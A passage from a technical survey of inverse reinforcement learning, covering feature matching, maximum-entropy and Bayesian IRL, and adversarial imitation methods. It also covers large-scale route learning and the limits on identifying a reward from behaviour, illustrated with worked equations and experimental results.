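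Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that a limited number of demonstrations is enough. With $k$ features and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, a sufficient number is

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For 15 features, an error of 5% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, this comes to about 77,000 demonstrations. The method needed far fewer in an experiment on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with one feature for each of 64 regions, where a handful of demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's return. A learner that copied the expert's action in states already seen and acted randomly elsewhere needed many times more demonstrations.

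### From a driving simulator to real machines

Abbeel and Ng's second experiment used a simulated motorway. The learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible. Of the 15 features, five represented the car's position across the road and ten represented the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds of the loop, the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

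| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, driver / learner | Time in right lane, driver / learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0% / 0.0% | 59.8% / 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47.0% / 57.6% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% / 0.0% | 70.6% / 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29.1% / 26.7% | +0.108 |
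| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | +0.009 |

The last two drivers collided equally often, but only one did so on purpose. The learned weights reflect this difference. For the driver who ignored other cars, collisions have a weight near zero and the middle lane has a weight of 0.81, which is enough to explain the crashes. Abbeel and Ng point out that the theory doesn't guarantee sensible weights, so this result is encouraging but not reliable. They also had no true reward for scoring the policies, and judged success by videos and by the features the algorithm was built to match.

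The best-known physical example was the autonomous helicopter at Stanford, where Abbeel and Ng worked. In slides on *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ge credits apprenticeship learning with solving previously unsolved control problems on real machines, including four-legged walking. Apprenticeship learning covers any use of expert demonstrations to learn a task, and demonstrations can also help engineers model how a machine moves. Success on a helicopter is therefore stronger evidence for learning from experts in general than for inferring their rewards.

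### Maximum-entropy IRL

As the two-lane example shows, many different mixtures of behaviour have the same average features, and feature matching provides no principle for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) considered all probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average features, and chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. This distribution makes one trajectory more likely than another only as far as matching those features requires.

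Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the features of a trajectory, summed over its states, and $\tilde\phi$ their average over the demonstrations. In a deterministic environment, the problem is

$$\max_P\;-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi(\tau)=\tilde\phi,\quad\sum_\tau P(\tau)=1.$$

Attach a vector of multipliers $w$ to the first constraint and a number $\eta$ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau)-1+w^\top\phi(\tau)+\eta=0$, and therefore

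$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(w^\top\phi(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau}\exp\big(w^\top\phi(\tau)\big).$$

The multipliers are reward weights. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Worse routes are less probable but still possible, so an expert who sometimes takes one no longer contradicts the model.

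Fitting the weights means making the $m$ demonstrations as probable as possible. Their average log-likelihood is

$$L(w)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log P(\tau_i\mid w)=w^\top\tilde\phi-\log Z(w).$$

The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the average of the features under the model, so

$$\nabla L(w)=\tilde\phi-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid w)\,\phi(\tau).$$

The gradient of $L$ is the expert's feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. If a feature occurs more often in the expert's behaviour than the model predicts, its weight goes up. At the optimum the two counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. In a deterministic environment, $L$ has no local maxima below the global maximum.

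Suppose a driver has three routes to work, lasting 10, 12 and 15 minutes, and chooses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The only feature is travel time, which averages 10.9 minutes over the driver's choices. With a starting weight of 0, the model assigns equal probability to all three routes, so its expected travel time is 12.3 minutes. The gradient is $10.9-12.3=-1.4$, so the weight on time becomes negative, reflecting the driver's dislike of long trips.

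A step of one tenth of the gradient gives a weight of −0.14. The model now gives the routes probabilities of 45%, 34% and 22%. The average travel time is 11.8 minutes, still longer than the driver's, so the weight falls further. It settles at about −0.44, where each extra minute makes a route 0.64 times as likely. The probabilities are then 66%, 27% and 7%. These match the driver's average but not the exact choices, because travel time alone can't explain why this driver takes the 12-minute route so rarely.

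The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so they cannot all be listed on a real map. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the possible end points, computing for each state the sum of $\exp(\text{return})$ over all paths from it. The probability of taking an action is the fraction of this sum that comes from paths beginning with that action. A forward pass from the starting state then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these visit counts by the states' features gives the second term of the gradient. If actions have random outcomes, the method is only approximate and assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

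### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They treated each of the road map's more than 300,000 segments as a state, with 900,000 possible moves between them. The 22 features included the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, then used about a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 for testing. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end.

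| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-by-action model | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, from 2006, searches for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than the alternatives by a margin. It works poorly when the drivers are imperfect and no reward makes their routes clearly the best. The action-by-action model assigns each turn a probability based on the best route available after it, so equally good routes can get different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first road before splitting. The model gives each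 road at the first junction 50%, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. These probabilities can change on the way back, where the junctions come in a different order. Maximum entropy gives each route one third in both directions.

The differences in the table are statistically significant, but predicting the fastest route already covers 72% of the distance, and the learned reward adds about six points. The advantage over the action-by-action model is clearer in the last column, where a difference of 1.06 means that maximum entropy made the drivers' actual routes almost three times as probable on average. The model could also predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, a task the same team took up in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). All of these tests measure how well the reward predicts people, not how well an agent trained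 on it would drive.

### A probability for every reward

All the methods so far end with one set of weights or one mixture of policies. Ramachandran and Amir instead kept every reward in play and gave each a probability. They assumed that an expert in state $s$ picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha\,Q^*(s,a,R))$, where $Q^*$ is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ expresses how reliable the expert is. Bayes' rule combines this with a prior, $P(R)$, which describes what rewards are plausible before seeing any behaviour:

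$$P(R\mid\text{behaviour})\;\propto\;P(R)\,\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\Big).$$

Inverse reward design, in the previous section, later applied the same reasoning to a written reward.

The prior can encode knowledge about the task, for example that most states have rewards near zero. With one prior of that kind and a complete, optimal expert policy, the most probable reward is the solution to Ng and Russell's program. But the most probable reward can be a poor summary of the posterior when several quite different rewards fit. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy is the one that is optimal for the posterior average of $R$, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in $R$. In their tests on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with experts who were good but not optimal, their method came closer than Ng and Russell's to both the true reward and the best achievable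 return.

### Features and planning

By 2008, researchers could infer useful rewards on grids, in a simple driving simulator and on a city map. The methods had two requirements that kept them from working on a robot with a camera.

The first was that someone had to choose the features. As *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes, much of the early work expressed the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Such a reward can't depend on anything the features leave out. The taxi model had no feature for the time of day, so it couldn't learn that drivers avoid a certain road only at rush hour. For the drawer task, someone would still have to write a program that measures how far open the drawer is in the camera image. Abbeel and Ng named automatic feature construction as an open problem in 2004, and neural networks later provided a way to do it.

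The second requirement was to solve a full planning problem at every step of learning. To check whether a guessed reward explains the expert's behaviour, the algorithm has to work out how an agent would behave under that reward. Abbeel and Ng solved a new reinforcement-learning problem in each of their 30 rounds, and the maximum-entropy gradient needs a backward and a forward pass for each new set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation by starting from the previous policy whenever they moved to a slightly different reward, but they still had to replan when the best policy changed. In 2024, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, introduced a method intended to avoid this repeated planning.

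Planning over Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments was feasible because a computer can store a value for each of them, which it can't do for every image a robot's camera might record.

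## Deep networks learn rewards from demonstrations, from 2015

Neural networks first removed the need for hand-picked features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaced the weighted sum of features with a network $R_\theta$ and kept the rest of the maximum-entropy method. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_s\big(\rho_E(s)-\rho_\theta(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(s),$$

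where $\rho_E(s)$ is how often the expert visits state $s$ and $\rho_\theta(s)$ is how often the model expects a visit. Training raises the reward of a state that the expert visits more often than expected and, because all states share the same weights, the rewards of similar states tend to rise too. Convolutional layers, which scan a grid for local patterns, could learn spatial features that someone would otherwise have had to program. *Watch This* (2016) applied the method to path planning in cities, with sensor measurements as the network's input.

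The planning requirement remained, because computing $\rho_\theta(s)$ still meant planning over the whole grid, and a robot arm has no such grid.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, found a way round this. In the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory has probability $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z$, where the normalising constant $Z$ sums over all possible trajectories. Finn and colleagues estimated $Z$ from $M$ trajectories that the robot had actually carried out:

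$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp\big(R_\theta(\tau_j)\big)}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is the probability density with which the robot's controller produces the trajectory. Dividing by it corrects for the robot trying some motions more often than others. The method does not require a model of how the arm or the objects move.

The estimate can be very poor if the samples miss the motions with high returns. Suppose one random motion in 10,000 puts a plate in a rack, and its return is 15 higher than that of any failure. Each success then counts $e^{15}\approx 3.3$ million times as much as a failure, so the successes make up 99.7% of $Z$. A batch of 100 random motions will contain no success 99% of the time, and in those cases the estimate will be more than 300 times too low.

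The best $q$ is proportional to $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))$, and a policy trained to maximise reward plus entropy approaches that distribution. Finn and colleagues therefore ran the current policy a few times, updated the reward using all samples so far, improved the policy slightly and repeated. They could thus learn the reward during a single run of policy training instead of starting a new run after each reward update.

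They tested it on a PR2, a two-armed robot, after guiding its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. The team's own hand-written cost function had produced an aggressive motion that cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only from camera images. They compared their method with relative entropy IRL, which does not adapt its sampling to the current reward.

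| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Policy trained along with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | – |

The last column is the real test of the learned reward. For pouring, the reward worked poorly when the team reused it for new cup positions, although a policy trained together with the reward at those positions usually succeeded. Finn and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the learned function tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the function. The method also did not fully solve the features problem. A separate network had first compressed the camera images into a few feature points, and attempts to learn a reward directly from pixels failed because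 too many rewards fitted the demonstrations.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

If the reward may end up in the bin, why learn one at all? Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what inferring a reward and then training on it achieves. Let

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_t\gamma^tP(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$. They proved that if the inferred reward can be any function at all, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's $\rho$. This is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with one feature for every state–action pair. Ho and Ermon then aimed for the match directly.

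Their method, GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. GAIL trains a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to output the probability that a state–action pair came from the expert:

$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

The policy receives the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is high where its behaviour looks like the expert's. The two networks take turns to improve.

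For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. The driver from the previous section spends 60% of the time in the right lane and 40% in the left. If the policy spends 90% of the time in the right lane, the discriminator outputs 0.4 for the right lane and 0.8 for the left. The rewards are 0.51 and 1.61, so the policy learns to spend more time in the left lane. Once it matches the driver's 60/40 split, both outputs are 0.5 and both rewards are 0.69.

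This is why the score does not work as a lasting reward. At convergence the score is the same everywhere, so a new agent trained on it would learn nothing about driving. A discriminator saved halfway through training is not much better, because it only penalizes whatever the policy was overdoing at the time.

GAIL worked well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a 3D humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. The demonstrations contained only one in every 20 time steps, which made the tasks hard for cloning. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive when given complete trajectories. GAIL also needs up to 25 million steps of practice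 on these benchmarks. Kostrikov and colleagues cut this by a factor of about 10 on average by reusing old experience.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the adversarial training but changed the discriminator so that a reward would be left at the end. They gave it the form

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

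The term $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the current policy's own probability, which is known, so the discriminator has to learn only $f$. The policy's reward is

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

which amounts to maximising $f$ plus entropy, as in the maximum-entropy model. When $D$ reaches 0.5 everywhere, $f$ does not become flat. It has to equal $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. If the expert turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, $f$ is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right.

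But such an $f$ still only describes what the expert does in one environment. If a wall forces the expert to go round on the left, $f$ rewards going left, and it will continue to do so after someone moves the wall. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential-based shaping. They can account for an action being good because of the states it leads to, which leaves $g$ to represent the reward for the current state itself. At the optimum, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the value of the state plus a constant.

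The proof requires the true reward to depend only on the state, and the environment to be deterministic. It also requires all the states to be connected through chains of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A chessboard on which the agent has to move to a neighbouring square every turn fails this condition, because each square leads only to squares of the opposite colour. The learned reward could then include a bonus for every white square. This would do no harm on the original board, but an agent that was later allowed to stand still might stay on white forever.

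Fu and colleagues also proved that a reward must depend only on the state to give the right policy under all possible dynamics. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a demonstrator who cares about how much force each action uses.

They tested transfer in two simulations. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal and must pass a wall on the left in training but on the right in the test. Only agents trained on the state-only reward $g(s)$ reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked. GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, had a return of −29.9. An adversarial form of guided cost learning, which evaluates whole trajectories at once, had returns of −41.8 with a state-only reward and −40.2 with a state–action reward.

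In the second simulation, a four-legged "ant" learned to run. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the reward learned with the original body.

| Method | Return of the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning, state–action reward | −44.8 |
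| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. It did not move forward at all with any of the alternatives. The baselines are not very strong, though. GAIL's policy was not trained on the new body, and adversarial guided cost learning had performed poorly even on the original tasks. Adversarial IRL with a reward that also depends on actions is a better comparison, and it failed too. Even the state-only reward led to less than half the return of the true reward.

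Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the half-cheetah, a running benchmark, adversarial IRL achieved a return of 1,839.8 with a state–action reward and 891.9 with a state-only reward.

### Rewards for never finishing

GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative. Rewards stop when an episode ends, so an agent can gain by prolonging the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another agent steps back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives the step back a reward of 0, because the expert never takes it. It gives 0.69 for going from 1 to 2 and 1.10 for reaching the goal. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44. A hand-written reward created the same incentive for the bicycle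 that circled its starting point.

Some researchers use $\log D$ instead, which is always negative and so gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early, even by falling over. The reward in adversarial IRL can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained policy from the demonstrator, so most rewards are negative and the agent also learns to stop early.

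This kind of bias can be mistaken for successful learning. The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that receives more reward the longer it stays upright. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's return and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned a reward.

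Their repair is to add a state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and to let the discriminator score it like any other. If its learned reward is $r_{\text{end}}$, the final step is worth

$$r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\,r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

When experts finish quickly and the agent does not, the end state is typical of the expert, so the agent gets a high reward for reaching it. In simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, training with GAIL's reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while an agent trained with the corrected method soon learned to imitate them.

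### Irrelevant differences

A discriminator can use any difference between expert and agent, even one unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. With some help, GAIL learned to lift a red block, but it failed when the researchers added two blocks that played no part in the task. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the expert perfectly whatever the arm did.

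They tested this explanation by starting the agent's training episodes with block positions taken from the demonstrations, and performance improved greatly. They also ran the discriminator on 25 new demonstrations, and it classified them as the agent's.

The problem gets worse as the agent improves. Once the agent moves like the expert, the discriminator can distinguish the two only by irrelevant details. General measures against overfitting don't solve this, because the discriminator has to be able to locate blocks to judge a lift.

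Żołna and colleagues' fix uses the first ten frames of every episode. Neither the expert nor the agent has done anything useful by then, so any difference between their frames must be irrelevant to the task. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training pushes it to get them wrong. The researchers also cut episodes short when the agent began to succeed, so that success remained typical of the expert. In the lifting task with extra blocks, the full method's best return in the first 12 hours was about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 when they only cut episodes short. The method also randomly changed the images' colour, brightness and cropping, and without these changes the return was about 10.

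Early frames reveal only differences present from the start, such as the colour of the gripper, so they won't help much if the lighting drifts during an episode. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) addresses demonstrations pooled from several sources by regularising the discriminator with causal invariance, the idea that a genuine cue should hold in every source.

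### Routes in Google Maps

Route planning doesn't need these adversarial methods, because the map already shows where each turn leads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) instead scaled up the older methods. Its authors believe it is the largest published study of IRL in a real setting. It had 200 million states, several hundred times as many as the Pittsburgh taxi study, and used 110 million training routes and a reward model with 360 million parameters. Training took 1.4 GPU-years.

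The algorithm saves computation by applying the maximum-entropy model only to the next ten steps of a route and assuming that the driver takes the best path from there. It trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method and gave slightly better routes. The team also split the world into regions and trained a separate model for each.

The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The predicted route exactly matched the real one on 49.6% of driving trips worldwide, up from 42.8% with the baseline, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, tested in nine metropolitan areas, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24.1%.

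Most of the improvement came from giving each road segment its own adjustable number, not from deep learning. In the nine test areas, the baseline matched 42.7% of driving routes, a linear reward 45.5% and a neural network 46.3%. A model with a number for every segment matched 49.3%, and adding the neural network raised this to 50.3%. The per-segment numbers often corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive correction for that segment.

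A learned reward has a practical advantage over a learned policy here. Google can compute each segment's reward once, store it and use a fast search to find the best route to any destination, while a policy would have to run at every step of every request. But as in Pittsburgh, accuracy means agreement with the routes people took. The recorded drivers had navigation switched on, so many were presumably following a route Google had suggested.

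### Avoiding the policy training

Training a policy on a robot still takes a lot of resources, even if it happens only once. Swamy and colleagues (2023) reduced the exploration by using the states that appear in the demonstrations, which *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes as complementary to its own methods. An article in Roy's thesis removes policy optimisation altogether. It uses a discriminator like that of adversarial IRL, but with a second policy in place of $\exp f$. As the discriminator improves, this second policy approaches the expert's, so it can become the agent's next policy. The agent learns to imitate the expert, but the method produces no separate reward to reuse elsewhere. The linear program that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025 produces a reward without repeated training, but only for problems small enough to fit in a table.

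Another option is to keep a hand-written reward for success and use the demonstrations only for guidance, as Asayesh and colleagues did in their 2026 drawer experiment.

### Demonstrations for language models

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which only the reward is missing. The state is the text so far, and each action appends a token (a word or part of one), so the dynamics are known exactly. Answers written by people serve as demonstrations, and the usual supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning on them. A model can also generate any number of its own answers without a robot or a simulator, so a discriminator could compare these with the human ones.

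The guarantee of adversarial IRL does not carry over to text generation. Each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so most states are not linked. This matters less than it would for a robot, because adding a token works the same way in every task, so the reward never has to work under different dynamics.

The problem of endings does carry over to language models. A model ends its answer by producing a special token, so a discriminator score that is positive for every token would reward it for continuing. If the only reward is for a correct answer, the discount factor determines how much length matters. Sun and van der Schaar point out that at $\gamma=1$ a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300, while a smaller $\gamma$ favours the shorter one.

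## Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward

An algorithm that has seen enough demonstrations to know exactly what the expert does in every state may still infer the wrong reward. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, even when the algorithm's model of the expert is correct. That model may also be wrong, for example because it treats a clumsy movement as deliberate. More demonstrations of the same task do not solve either problem.

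### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Excluding the all-zero reward, which explains any behaviour, still leaves a large family of candidates. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward various kinds of data cannot detect. Three of these changes never alter which policies are optimal in a given environment:

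- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$.
- Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same.

Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes can leave behaviour unchanged in one environment but change it in another. Suppose a robot arm faces a closed drawer with a weak handle. Leaving the drawer alone gives a reward of 1. Pulling the handle is equally likely to open the drawer, for a reward of 10, or break the handle, for a reward of −10, so the expected reward is 0. A learned reward that swaps these two values also gives pulling an expected reward of 0, so under either reward the arm leaves the drawer alone. If the arm moves to a drawer whose handle holds only 10% of the time, the expected reward for pulling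 becomes −8 under the true reward and 8 under the learned one. An agent trained on the learned reward would therefore pull the handle and usually break it.

Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that redistribution can give the learned reward any average in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments. The result requires a reward that depends on the next state, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action leaves nothing to redistribute.

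A shaping bonus can depend on the next state. A reward model that takes only the state and action as input has to use the average bonus under the training dynamics, and that average is wrong once the dynamics change.

### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much freedom remains when the expert maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times entropy. Pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward then makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

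$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy places 400 independent constraints on them, which leaves one free number, $v$, for each state. Because $P$ describes the demonstrator's environment, a wrong choice of $v$ gives a reward that depends on where actions led in that environment, even after they start to lead elsewhere. Fu and colleagues' agents had this problem when the wall in the maze moved.

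Behaviour shows only the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what it makes possible later. Suppose an action gives a reward of $x$ at once and $y$ one step later, the alternative gives none, and $\lambda=1$. The log-odds of choosing the action are then $x+\gamma y$. If a person with $\gamma=0.9$ chooses it 94% of the time, the log-odds are 2.8, which fits both $x=2.8$, $y=0$ and $x=-8$, $y=12$. If a second person with the same reward and $\gamma=0.5$ chooses it 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2.0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.4y=0.8$, so $y=2$ and $x=1$.

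Cao and colleagues proved that, in general, behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. A second environment would also determine the rewards in the drawer example, because 10 and −10 are the only rewards that average to 0 with the first handle and −8 with the second.

The "sufficiently different" condition can fail. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, in terms of shaping, that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can make the two shaped rewards identical. Near-failures are also a problem with real data. If the two people had discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.1 in the measured log-odds would shift $y$ by 10.

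### Demonstrations compared with comparisons

Skalse and colleagues did the same accounting for other kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who takes only optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by an expert who takes better actions more often | Shaping and redistribution |
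| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of runs | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any pieces of runs | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale; in some environments, everything but the order of the rewards and which are zero |

A judge who makes mistakes provides more information than one who never does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a judge chooses the first of two clips 73% of the time, its return is 1 higher than the second's, and if the judge chooses it 95% of the time, its return is about 3 higher. An error-free judge would choose the first clip every time in both cases, which reveals only the order. The order isn't enough when outcomes are random. For example, if three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, the middle one is worse than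 an even chance of the other two. If they are worth 0, 9 and 10, the order is the same, but the middle one is better than that even chance.

These results somewhat overstate how much comparisons reveal about the reward. They assume that people's mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly and that people judge clips by summed reward, though later work on regret-based preferences disputes the second assumption. They also allow a person to compare a single step with no steps at all. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison. Yet that constant can determine whether an agent prolongs an episode, as it did with GAIL.

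Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will stay in the same environment. Every source in the table except error-free comparisons provides enough information to find an optimal policy there.

### The distance between two rewards

To check a learned reward against a known one, subtracting them is no use. A reward and the same reward multiplied by 1,000 are far apart but produce the same behaviour, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together and produce opposite behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which needs no policy training. Its first step removes any shaping by replacing $R$ with

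$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random. If someone adds a shaping term to $R$, the expectation subtracts it again. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

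*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* compares two rewards for a grid of nine cells. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so a trained agent's behaviour would suggest that they are equivalent. But their EPIC distance is 0.27, and equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. The optimal policies differ if the agent can slip, because one of the rewards then makes it worth taking a penalty of 1 to keep away from a cliff with a penalty of 4.

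Gleave and colleagues then tested whether EPIC distance predicts how well a newly trained policy will do. They used the point maze from Fu and colleagues' experiment, generated synthetic training data from the true reward, and measured the distance on transitions from a policy that moves at random.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
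| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state–action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained on either reward failed. One of these rewards was state-only, the type that had transferred in Fu and colleagues' version of the experiment.

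Mirage is a reward function designed to fool EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions. Mirage equals the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. A random policy rarely goes there, so the distance computed from its transitions is tiny. The distance rises to 0.397 with transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. EPIC therefore ignores errors in places that the sample misses, and a trained agent may seek out those places.

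EPIC is sensitive to redistribution, so it treats the two drawer rewards as different even if the handle always holds half the time. This is sensible if the dynamics may change but too strict if they won't. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that ignore scaling, shaping and redistribution, and are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one such distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in continuous environments are rough. For a simulated arm, two equivalent rewards were estimated to be 0.90 apart, although every non-equivalent pair tested was further apart.

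### Goals and mistakes

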